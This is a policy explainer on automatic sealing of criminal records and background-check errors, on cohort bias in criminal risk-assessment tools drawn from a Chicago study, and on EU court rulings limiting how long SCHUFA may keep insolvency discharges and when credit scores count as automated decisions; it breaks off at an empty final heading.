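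A program regularly checks each conviction in the state's criminal history database to see whether the offence is eligible for sealing, the sentence is complete, the waiting period is over and the person has had no new conviction since. In Virginia the state police do this every month and pass the eligible cases to the courts, according to FlawFinder, a site that summarises statutes. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) notes that most states exclude sex crimes, felony domestic violence, human trafficking, child abuse and terrorism.

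The check for new convictions is the hardest to automate because police files usually identify people by a number linked to their fingerprints, while court files may have only a name and date of birth. The program has to determine whether the David Harris convicted in one county is the same man as the one convicted in another. It will seal a record too early if it misses a real match, while a false match leaves someone who has earned a sealed record without one, and nobody tells him why. This is ordinary record matching and doesn't require machine learning.

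Waiting periods vary widely, as the table shows. The figures come from *Clean Slate Laws* (McAuliffe, 2026), a survey for the screening firm Accurate, and from the Clean Slate Initiative's *The Show-Me State Showed Us How It's Done*.

| State | Wait for misdemeanours | Wait for felonies | Automatic sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 7 years for most | 10 years for some lower-level ones | Delayed |
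| Missouri (drug possession and paraphernalia only) | 1 year | 3 years | Due by January 2027 |
| New York | 3 years | 8 years for most | Due by November 2027 |
| Virginia | 7 years for listed offences | Not automatic | Law in force since July 2026 |

Several of the fourteen states have a law but no working system. Illinois will not start automatic sealing until 2029. Oklahoma passed its law in 2022 and now expects to start in November 2027. Washington's provisions, also from 2022, are not yet in effect. Maine's governor vetoed a bill in April 2026.

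Where automated sealing is running, it reaches far more records than applications do. An advocate quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Clean Slate Initiative Drives National Push for Automated Record Sealing* said that Pennsylvania had sealed 56 million records. The state has about 13 million residents, so the figure must count separate entries, not people. Under New York's old petition system, 99.8% of eligible people had not sealed their records, according to Code for America, the non-profit that wrote San Francisco's cannabis software.

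Police can still read a sealed record, and most federal databases keep it. In New York, schools, nursing homes, Uber and Lyft can see sealed convictions too, according to the legal information site LawHelpNY.

People whose convictions fall outside the automatic process must still petition a court, and AI has made that cheaper. *For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* (Hsu, 2026) describes Rasa Legal, a start-up founded by Noella Sudbury, a former public defender in Utah. People in Utah, Arizona or Pennsylvania can use its app to find out in about three minutes whether they qualify. AI then helps draft the petition, including the statement explaining why the judge should grant it. A case that used to take ten to twelve hours of work now takes about five, and costs the client $500. Rasa's lawyers review everything before it goes out because the software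 has made mistakes, especially early on. Courts approve more than 90% of the petitions.

Hsu reports that Rasa has helped 34,000 people clear their records since 2022, but ImpactAlpha's *Rasa Legal raises $5 million to help people clear criminal records* reports that Rasa's lawyers had expunged 5,000 cases. The reports may be from different times, or the larger figure may include people who used the app and then cleared their records some other way. Both numbers are small compared with the at least 20 million Americans who could have cleared some or all of their record but had not, according to a 2020 estimate that Hsu cites.

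### How a sealed record still reaches an employer

Suppose a court in Richmond, Virginia, convicted Denise of shoplifting in 2016, and she has had no convictions since. In 2019, a data broker bought the court's records in bulk and sold copies to several screening firms. The state police later identify her case for sealing and the court seals it, so anyone who looks her up at the courthouse finds nothing. But an employer who orders a report from one of the screening firms may still read about the shoplifting.

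Under a Virginia law that took effect in July 2026, screening firms must register with the state police and pay $30,000 a year to receive sealing orders electronically (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). A firm that knows a court has sealed a record must promptly "delete" it, wherever the firm got it. This means the firm must stop passing the record on, but it may keep a copy to resolve disputes. Denise could sue a firm that broke the law for $1,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater.

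The feed of sealing orders is itself a valuable list of people with convictions, so Virginia makes firms promise to use the orders only to delete records and to destroy the orders afterwards.

The law, which exempts the media, also requires each report to give the date the firm collected the record and to warn that a court may have sealed it since. A human reader can see that information from 2019 might be out of date, but software that turns the report into a score may ignore the warning. The law's duties concern records, so it is unclear what happens to a score that a firm calculated before a court sealed the record.

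Stale copies are only one source of error. *The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared the official records of 101 people in New Jersey with two private background checks on each, one from a regulated company and one from an unregulated website. The regulated checks listed at least one entry missing from the official record for 60% of participants, and the unregulated checks for 50%. For about nine in ten people, the checks also left out something they should have included. The sample is small and from a single state, but the errors were so common that employers relying on such checks must often be rejecting people because of incorrect information and hiring others without knowing their full records.

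Outdated databases can also mislead courts. In *Big Data*, Cromartie describes a Colorado man whose former partner sought a protection order against him. Her lawyer found his expunged record in a private online database that nobody had updated. The man had not known that a copy existed. The judge admitted it in evidence, and Cromartie says it led to a permanent order. Outsiders can't check the account because Colorado keeps the names in such cases confidential, but it shows a difficulty with sealing that Virginia's penalties don't solve: the record was accurate when the database collected it, and it may have been relevant to whether the woman was in danger.

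### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The main federal control on these companies is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which covers any "consumer reporting agency", including most firms that sell background checks. After seven years, it bars them from reporting arrests that did not lead to a conviction and most other negative information. The limit originally covered convictions too, but Congress exempted them in 1998. Denise's shoplifting conviction can therefore appear in reports for the rest of her life unless a state seals it or sets its own limit, as California does at seven years. The federal limit also does not apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, a figure that Congress last raised in 1996.

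The Act's duty of accuracy is stricter for public records. An agency that reports a public record likely to hurt someone's job prospects must either tell the person at the time or have strict procedures for keeping such records complete and up to date. In 2012 the screening company HireRight paid $2.6 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that, among other things, it failed to reflect expungements in its reports.

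The duty requires good procedures, but these can still produce a wrong report. People also cannot always sue over errors that stay in a company's files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had used names alone to flag 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages over those flags, because the company had not sent the others' reports to any business.

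A pending lawsuit will test whether the Act covers AI hiring profiles. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. According to their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, the company gathers information about applicants from third parties, including social media profiles and location data, and scores each person from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs allege that employers often discard low scorers before anyone reads their applications, and that applicants cannot see or correct their profiles. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the scores are biased. The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Under Fire*, 2026), which could add up to a very large sum in a class action.

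The case depends on what counts as assembling or evaluating information about people in order to supply reports to others. Eightfold argues that it only makes software that employers use to analyse, for their own purposes, information provided by applicants, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). That defence would be strong if the software used only the employer's own applications, but it is much weaker if the company adds outside data, as the plaintiffs allege. In 2024 the federal consumer bureau issued guidance close to the plaintiffs' view, but withdrew it in May 2025, as FindLaw reports. The case had moved to federal court by April, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still listed it as undecided on 1 October.

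If the plaintiffs win, the seven-year limit would apply to AI profiles too. An old arrest without a conviction could not lawfully lower someone's score, even if the software expressed it as a number, but an old conviction still could.

### How quickly the risk falls

The risk of a new arrest falls as people go years without one, which weakens the case for Congress's exception for convictions. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura followed about 88,000 people whom police in New York State had arrested for the first time in 1980. For those arrested for robbery at eighteen, the risk fell to that of other people their age after 7.7 years without a new arrest. It took 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 for burglary. The risk took longer to fall that far for people first arrested at sixteen.

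The study's comparison group was the general population, which includes people with records. The risk took longer to approach that of people who had never been arrested, and it stayed slightly higher. The study covered only first arrests, so it provides little evidence about someone with ten convictions. Its New York records also would not show an arrest in Florida.

Among people who avoid a new conviction, the average risk of reconviction would fall over time even if nobody reformed. Suppose 100 people have just been convicted. Half have a 30% chance of a new conviction each year and half have a 2% chance, so the average is 16%. After seven years, about 47 of them have had no new conviction, and all but four of those come from the low-risk half. The average risk among the 47 is now 4.4%, although no individual's risk has changed. A clean record since the conviction is evidence that someone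 was low-risk from the start. People also age and settle down, so the average falls faster than in this example.

In *Providing Another Chance* (2022), Shawn Bushway and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a risk prediction should be made as of the date of the background check and should count the years without a conviction as evidence. Many risk tools instead estimate the risk of reoffending at conviction or release, years before an employer runs a check. A man rated high-risk when he left prison ten years ago, with no convictions since, may now be a safer choice than someone rated low-risk last month. A screening product that reports "felony conviction" without accounting for that time gives the employer an outdated estimate, even if the record is correct.

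### Whether clearing a record helps

*Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr, 2020) provides the best-known evidence, using state police and wage data from Michigan. At the time, people had to wait at least five years and then persuade a judge to grant an expungement. Only 6.5% of eligible people got one within five years. Within five years of getting one, 7.1% had been arrested again and 4.2% convicted, which compares well with the general population. Their wages rose by more than 22% within a year, relative to their previous trend, mostly because people who had been out of work found jobs. Hsu's article on Rasa gives the same wage figure without naming a study.

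In *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, Amanda Agan and colleagues (2024) linked court records to federal tax data to study laws that cleared people's existing records, including Pennsylvania's Clean Slate law. They found, however, that employment and earnings did not improve on average after records were cleared.

Much of the difference comes from who was in each study. Michigan's applicants chose to apply, and a judge then chose among them. Someone who spends months on a petition has probably just decided to look for better work, and might have found it anyway. Automatic sealing reaches everyone who qualifies, including people who are content in their jobs, have retired or have stopped looking for work.

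*The Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, another study by Agan and colleagues, compared both groups in San Joaquin County, California, where officials had reduced many old felonies to misdemeanours, some on request but more without one. Employment improved for people who had probably asked for the reduction, but not for the rest. The researchers then wrote to some of those who had not asked, in case they didn't know about the reduction, but this made no difference to their employment. A reduced felony is still visible, so the study doesn't directly test sealing, but it suggests that much of Michigan's 22% was due to differences in who applied.

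Timing may matter too, because sealing a record after seven or ten years cannot give back the jobs a person failed to get in the first two, or the experience those jobs would have provided. Legislators face a dilemma because sealing would help most in the same years when a conviction is most predictive of another.

In one exception to the disappointing results, people whose records the state cleared became more likely to work for gig platforms, which often run a background check but hold no interview. This is roughly how sealing should work, since removing a record changes the decision when software bases the decision on that record. Sealing may therefore become more useful than these studies found as employers automate more of their hiring, provided outdated copies of the records are removed too.

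There are reasons to seal records even if doing so doesn't raise wages. These studies measured work, but not whether people could rent a home. Also, if someone's risk of offending is now close to their neighbours', rejecting them for an old shoplifting conviction is a mistake, whether or not another employer would have hired them.

### Guessing when records are hidden

The main objection to sealing is that it may hurt people who never had a record. An employer who wants to avoid applicants with convictions but cannot see who has them may avoid groups in which convictions are more common. Black men with clean records would then lose job opportunities because other people's records are sealed.

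"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about convictions on the application form, though they may check later. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Where the form asked about convictions, applicants without one got 63% more callbacks than those with one. White applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than black applicants with similar applications before the laws, and 43% more afterwards.

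In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen looked at employment rather than callbacks. They used government surveys to compare places that adopted these laws at different times, and found that the laws also reduced employment among young black men without college degrees, by 3.4 percentage points.

That second result is now less certain. Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in how the study had dated the laws. The estimate hardly changed in the smaller of two national surveys, but they no longer found an effect in the much larger one. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that the laws raised employment among residents of high-crime neighbourhoods by up to 4%. The callback experiment has held up better, and its results are hard to explain unless employers were guessing to some extent.

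Sealing gives employers less reason than ban the box does to guess who has a record. Under ban the box, an employer sorting applications can't tell a man convicted last month from one who has never been in court. Under New York's law, a recent conviction still shows up in a background check, and the only people with convictions who appear to have no record are those who have stayed out of trouble for years. An employer who understood this would have little to gain from guessing. But many employers may not understand it, and no comparable field experiment seems to have tested a Clean Slate law.

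Other kinds of reassurance also make employers more willing to hire people with records. In *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, Zoe Cullen, Will Dobbie and Mitchell Hoffman (2023) asked businesses on a staffing platform whether they would accept such workers. The businesses knew their answers could affect which workers they got. At first, 39% said they would. The share rose above half if the platform offered insurance against crime and damage, one review of the worker's past performance, or a clean background check covering only the past year.

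### Whether software guesses too

A hiring model can infer a hidden record without anyone intending it. In an invented example, 20% of applicants have a conviction, and 60% of those have a gap of more than a year in their work history, compared with 10% of everyone else. Among applicants with a gap, 60% then have a conviction, three times the overall rate. The gap has become a proxy, meaning permitted data that lets a system infer barred data. Postcodes, the type of past jobs and a certificate from a prison education course could all add to the estimate.

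How the model uses such proxies depends on what its developers trained it to predict. If they trained it on the past choices of recruiters who rejected people with convictions, hiding the conviction will make the model rely more on the employment gap and the postcode. If they trained it on how well people did the job, and old convictions made no difference to that, inferring those convictions would not improve its predictions, though it could still penalise the gap for other reasons. A person guessing who has a conviction may also overestimate how many black applicants do. A well-fitted model would get the average right, but it would still apply that average to individuals who have never broken the law.

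Language models respond to such clues, though not always with the bias one might expect. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found that three models used to match CVs to jobs favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave leading chatbots more realistic hiring tasks and found that they favoured black and female candidates, by up to 12%. The models did this even when the only clue to race was the college a candidate had attended. Neither study tested whether models infer criminal records, and both used models that companies have since replaced. But the findings make it hard to argue that removing a name or a tick-box stops a model from inferring what it indicated.

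Software is at least easier to test than people. Agan and Starr needed thousands of applications because they could send each employer only a few. A developer can run the same CV through a model with and without a work gap, or with two different postcodes, as often as necessary. Getting companies to do this and publish the results is the difficult part.

American law could give them a reason. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a racial group without a good business reason, whatever the employer intended. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 a federal judge let California discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday over its screening tools. The claims remain unproven and concern race, age and disability, not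 convictions. The federal government is moving away from the doctrine. Mills reports that the Justice Department argued in a memo that month that federal disparate impact guidelines conflicted with the civil rights statute behind them. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that they would keep enforcing the doctrine.

### China's sealing of minor offences

China went further than any American state on 1 January 2026, when a revised law on minor public-order offences took effect. The police punish these offences, which include brawling, gambling, petty theft and drug use, without a criminal trial. The penalty is a fine or detention, usually for up to fifteen days. Article 136 requires the authorities to seal the records and forbids giving them to anyone except state bodies for casework and organisations that national rules entitle to check them. Both must keep what they learn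 confidential.

The rule attracted little attention until late 2025, when people on Chinese social media noticed that it covered drug use. In a popular comment, someone asked which "young master" had been taking drugs, implying that legislators wanted to protect somebody's rich son. Others thought the rule insulted the police officers who had died fighting the drug trade. Supporters replied that trafficking was still a crime and not covered by the rule, that sealing did not delete anything, and that the police would continue to monitor known users. They also argued that a punishment of a few days should not keep someone out of work for decades.

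American states usually clear cannabis records after voters or legislators have decided that using the drug should be legal. Nobody in this dispute proposed legalizing drug use in China, where most people strongly disapprove of it. A state can condemn an act and still limit how long others may hold it against someone, as Virginia does with shoplifting. But Virginia makes Denise wait seven years, whereas Article 136 has no waiting period. The research on falling risk therefore doesn't support sealing a drug user's record the day after the offence, and the case for doing so has to rest on how minor the offence was. A waiting period of a few years would have met much of the public's objection, because only people who had stopped using drugs would have benefited.

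## Risk scores built on an earlier generation

Someone can get an outdated risk score even if their file is accurate, up to date and has no old entries to seal or erase. Developers build risk tools using data on people whose later lives are already known, and those people reached a given age years before the people being scored. If crime or policing has changed since then, the score may be wrong.

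### How a risk tool learns

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, explain that in machine learning, a training program finds the weights that best connect the facts in past cases to their outcomes, and a prediction program applies those weights to new people. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial points table, used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

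As with the cannabis arrests, the weights are accurate only while the facts are related to outcomes as they were in the past. The same is true of a more sophisticated program, because it learns from the same people.

### The Chicago study

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested the assumption on 1,057 people from Chicago. The data came from a project that began following children from a representative sample of the city's neighbourhoods in the mid-1990s, and included details of their childhoods and their Illinois arrest records up to 2020. The older participants were born between 1979 and 1988 and the younger ones in the mid-1990s.

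They trained models on the older group to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger group. One model used six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant background of the person's main caregiver. Another used thirty-five, including household income and neighbourhood crime.

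Both models gave nearly correct probabilities of arrest for the older group but overestimated them for the younger one. The researchers measured this with a calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted probabilities match how often arrests happen and lower when the predictions are too high. For the younger group, the model with six factors had a slope of 0.53, so it overpredicted arrest by about 89% (1/0.53 ≈ 1.89). The model with thirty-five factors had a slope of 0.64 and overpredicted arrest by about 56%.

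Suppose the six-factor model gave a man born in 1995 a 40% chance of arrest. The actual rate among people with his score would be about 21% (40% × 0.53). A youth programme that treated anyone above 30% as high-risk would misclassify him as high-risk.

Montana and colleagues define cohort bias as systematic error from applying a model trained on one birth generation to a later one. They found it with every type of model they tried. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* uses the same term for a different problem, in which developers overlook some groups of patients.

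The models also became worse at ranking people by risk. The usual measure is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who was later arrested than to a randomly chosen person who was not. Random guessing would give 0.5. The figure fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the six-factor model, but only from 0.730 to 0.712 for the larger one.

The researchers then ranked the younger group by risk twice, once with a model trained on the older group and once with a model trained on the younger group. Across eight versions of this test, an average of only 53% of the people in the highest-risk quarter of one ranking were also in the highest-risk quarter of the other. Chance would produce 25%.

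Some of this disagreement may be unrelated to social change, because models trained on two small samples would rank people somewhat differently even if the samples came from the same generation. The researchers point out that different methods agreed much better when ranking the older group, with overlaps of 65% to 98%, but those methods were all trained on data from the same people. The overprediction is stronger evidence of a real change.

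The error was also not a form of racial bias. The six-factor model's slopes for the younger group were between 0.45 and 0.60 in all three categories the researchers used (black, Latino, and white or other). An audit that only compared races could therefore miss most of the error.

Real risk tools often rely heavily on criminal history, so the researchers added whether police had arrested the person at 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from ages 19 to 24. The slopes rose to 0.60 and 0.74, so the predictions were still about 67% and 35% too high.

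### Why lowering every score is not enough

If the risk factors still predicted arrest as they did before, a developer could fix the scores completely by lowering every prediction to match the new arrest rate. To test whether they did, Montana and colleagues trained the six-factor model separately on each group and compared the weights. The table shows some of these weights. A positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it.

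| Factor | Weight in the older group | Weight in the younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.77 | −1.70 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 |

When every factor is zero, the predicted risk is about 32% in the older group and 15% in the younger. Lowering every score could correct for that difference, but it would not change the old weight on each factor or the order in which people rank. Having an immigrant caregiver, for instance, was associated with fewer arrests in the older group and more in the younger.

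The individual weights are uncertain because the samples are small. The change for poverty could be due to chance, and which weights shifted depended on the version of the model. The researchers are more confident that the overall pattern was unstable.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs, from retraining, which changes the model itself. Recalibration may be nearly enough in some fields. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested credit models on a later period and found that recalibration removed 64% to 93% of the error in their probabilities. But the recalibration used outcomes from that period, which a lender would not have had when deciding on the loans.

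### Changed behaviour and changed policing

The Harvard sociologist Robert Sampson, who co-wrote the Chicago study, reports in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026) that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder by nearly 100%. At an event two months later, he gave lower figures of around 75% "in some areas" for drug arrests and 90% for disorder, according to the transcript in Vital City's *Does When We're Born Make Us Who We Are?*. Violence also fell, as did children's exposure to lead, which harms their development. By age 20, people born in the mid-1990s had half the arrest rate of people born in the early to mid-1980s.

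These changes mattered as much as traits that criminologists usually treat as stable. In *Marked by Time*, Sampson reports that people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) found in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* that a person's birth cohort made more difference to their pattern of arrests than whether their parents had received welfare.

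Only part of the gap between the generations reflects a change in norms. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data, which attributed the gap in roughly equal parts to changes in criminal behaviour and in police enforcement. If fewer young people steal cars, an old tool is wrong about how they will behave, though the norm against theft has not changed. The tool is wrong about what the police will do if they stop arresting people for drinking on the street, even if young people behave exactly as before.

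Enforcement can change without a change in norms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that the gap between recorded and actual crime can vary with police resources. Softer attitudes to drugs alone cannot explain the Chicago result, because Montana and colleagues found almost the same result when they left out drug arrests.

A risk tool meant to protect the public should predict crime, but developers usually have data only on arrests or convictions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* used data on nearly 26,000 people arrested for felonies but had to simulate their later offences, which nobody could observe directly. Retraining a tool on recent arrests makes it reflect current policing. If the police now concentrate on one neighbourhood, the tool will rate the residents there as riskier whether or not they commit more crime.

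### The character trap

Sampson also argues that exaggerated predictions can help bring about the behaviour they predict. Courts, employers and landlords treat a person's criminal record or high risk score as evidence of a fixed criminal character, and refuse them bail, a job or a home. The person loses the relationships and opportunities that keep most people out of trouble, and may then behave as predicted. Sampson calls this cycle the "character trap".

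The Chicago study did not test for this cycle, because it compared predictions with arrests and no court had acted on the predictions. If the cycle exists, it would make cohort bias harder to detect, because the people most harmed by a false prediction would seem to confirm it.

Detaining people before trial can also hide a risk tool's errors. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that when a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. If an old tool wrongly rates a young man as high-risk and the judge detains him, nobody will see an outcome that contradicts the score. Developers who retrain the tool on released defendants will have no data on his case.

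### How far the result applies

The study covered one city, and no court used its models. Its participants were ordinary children, most of whom were rarely or never arrested, whereas pretrial tools assess people who have just been arrested. Those tools also usually predict less than seven years ahead, although the researchers got similar results when they predicted only arrests between ages 22 and 24. They say the next step is to study people already in the justice system.

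The error may be smaller for people with long records. Neil and colleagues estimated that 4.9% of the older group and 3.7% of the younger were persistent, high-rate offenders, a much smaller difference than for people with occasional arrests. That difference was statistically significant only after they adjusted for family background and other traits. The error could also reverse. Arrests have stopped falling or begun to rise in some places, and a model trained on data from a less violent period would underestimate risk in a more violent one.

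There is less independent evidence than a list of publications might suggest. Ludwig's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the second item titled *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023) as a comment on the first. Ludwig wrote the comment with Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan; the three are researchers at Chicago and Cornell.

Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) reports that studies of real defendants have generally confirmed the accuracy of pretrial risk tools, including a test of the federal tool on more than 85,000 people. However, a tool can rank people well and still exaggerate how dangerous they are. An accurate ranking is enough to fill fifty places on a job scheme for those most at risk of arrest, but it can't by itself justify locking up the highest-ranked quarter of a group, because they may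 not be dangerous.

Judges may also have outdated ideas about risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which New Jersey judges predicted in 1977 and 1978 whether 960 defendants would reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what had happened was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. A judge who started work during the murder wave of the early 1990s may still expect teenagers to behave as they did then. Montana and colleagues accept this possibility and do not want courts to abandon risk tools, but they say researchers need to study how well judges update their beliefs.

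Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that algorithms are easier to improve than people, which is a good argument for using tools that somebody maintains. But a tool that nobody updates keeps applying the same weights to everyone, whereas a judge at least sees new defendants every week.

### How often anyone updates the tools

Tools commonly go ten or even more than fifteen years without an update, according to Montana and colleagues. New York City predicted whether defendants would miss their court dates with a tool from 2003 that it didn't change until 2020. Ludwig and Mullainathan helped build a newer tool for the city. There are no complete national figures, because American justice agencies mostly report such data voluntarily.

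Agencies are more likely to validate a tool, or check its predictions against what happened. California required every pretrial agency using a risk tool to validate its tool by July 2021 and publish the results, according to the Judicial Council of California. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) reports that the state now requires an audit every three years. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reports that agencies must also disclose how much weight each factor carries.

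The UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* notes that researchers have checked the assessment in several places, including Kentucky in 2018, Texas in 2020 and California in 2021. But an undated document from the NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies, describes a handful of counties that relied on a tool while acknowledging that nobody had validated it for their use.

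A single check can also go out of date. A tool's probabilities can gradually become less accurate, which medical researchers call calibration drift. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) lists causes such as new kinds of patients, changes in how common a disease is, and doctors changing their behaviour in response to the tool. It recommends tracking the error over time instead of reporting it once. Courts could do the same by comparing each year's predictions with what happened. This would reveal, for example, whether a new support programme had lowered the risk below what an old tool predicted.

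If the predictions have drifted, retraining can help, but it can't bring every tool up to date. Developers can't know whether police will arrest someone between the ages of 17 and 24 until that person turns 25. A model finished today and used on 17-year-olds has therefore learned from people at least eight years older. In Chicago, the age gap between the groups was as little as six years. Pretrial tools have a shorter delay, because most cases end much sooner.

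Montana and colleagues suggest giving recent cases more weight in training and adding measures of the social changes that affect a whole generation. They have not found measures that work. Adding data on poverty, housing and race in the participants' neighbourhoods at different ages did not reduce the bias.

Frequent retraining can also be unfair to someone who is assessed more than once. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) warns that a prisoner's progress may not show up if a new model gives less weight to the things the prisoner has improved. Someone who finished a drug treatment course because the old model rewarded it could see no change in his score. When a prison changes models, it could calculate the prisoner's score with both, so he and the parole board can see how much of any change is due to his own behaviour.

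## Discharged debts in German credit scores

Credit scores are easier to keep current than criminal risk tools, partly because a lender finds out within months whether a borrower is paying, while developers of risk tools wait years to learn whether somebody was arrested. Arguments about old data in lending are therefore mostly about how far back a person's own file should go. In December 2023, in a dispute over German credit files, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set a limit under the right to erasure. That right has no fixed time limit, so the court took one from a German rule about a public register.

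### How a discharge stayed on file

SCHUFA is a private company that tells German banks, phone companies and other businesses how likely people are to pay their debts. It copies some data from public registers and gets reports of unpaid bills from its business customers. According to Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention*, SCHUFA calculates a person's score by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has.

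Germans who cannot pay their debts can go through insolvency proceedings, after which a court may grant a discharge, which releases them from whatever they still owe. The authorities publish the discharge online in the insolvency register and must delete the notice within six months of the decision becoming final. SCHUFA, a credit agency, copied these notices, kept them for three years and counted them against people when assessing their creditworthiness. The three-year period came from a code of conduct that the credit agencies' association had written and the data protection authority had approved.

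Two people, known in the case as UF and AB, obtained early discharges in December 2020 and March 2021 and asked SCHUFA to delete its copies. SCHUFA replied that the six-month rule did not apply to it. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse agreed with SCHUFA, so UF and AB sued the commissioner in a Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret EU law.

### Why three years was too long

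EU data protection law lets a company use personal data without consent if it meets three conditions. The company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the person concerned must not outweigh it. In *UF and AB v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU readily accepted that there was a legitimate interest. Lenders want to know whether applicants can repay, and EU law requires them to check.

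The second condition, necessity, was harder to assess. The court asked whether a shorter storage period would serve lenders reasonably well, and decided that it could not answer without also weighing the interests of the person whose data was stored. It therefore considered the second and third conditions together.

Reliable information protects lenders against fraud and other risks. But a discharge is sensitive information that makes it harder for a person to obtain basic necessities, and the harm grows the longer an agency keeps it. German law was decisive because the legislature, by limiting register entries to six months, had already put the person's interests first after that time. A discharge is also supposed to let people take part in economic life again, which would be difficult if agencies kept counting it against them after it was deleted from the register.

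Keeping the entry beyond six months was therefore unlawful, and a company must erase data it processes unlawfully. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA needed its own copy during the six months, when anyone could consult the register. Even if SCHUFA did need a copy, people could object, and it would have to delete the entry unless it showed a compelling reason to keep it.

The approved code of conduct didn't protect SCHUFA, because a code that specifies how the law applies can't allow what the law forbids. The commissioner had also argued that judges could check only whether he had handled the complaint properly, but the CJEU held that they could review his whole decision. Otherwise, an industry could agree a retention period with its regulator and nobody could challenge it. SCHUFA had already cut its own retention period to six months in spring 2023, soon after the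 court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, sided with UF and AB.

The judges held that after six months a discharge's usefulness to lenders could no longer justify the harm, though they did not find that it stops predicting anything by then. The limit depends on how long German rules keep discharges in the register. If that period were three years, much of the case against SCHUFA keeping them for three years would disappear.

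### When a score is itself a decision

On the same day, the CJEU decided a second SCHUFA case. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and explained in general terms how the scoring worked, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since the bank chose whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because the bank cannot explain the score and the company that can would have no duty to.

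Such decisions are still lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and contains suitable safeguards. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* discusses section 31 of Germany's data protection act, which covers scoring. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) notes that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether this section was a valid exception.

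In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough.

Neither ruling on automated decisions limits how old the data may be, but the rulings could help people discover that an old entry had lowered their score. Without knowing this, they would find it hard to challenge the score. A bank can avoid Article 22 by having staff consider other factors besides the score, but if they nearly always follow the score, the bank is still relying on it heavily.

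### Why settled defaults may stay longer

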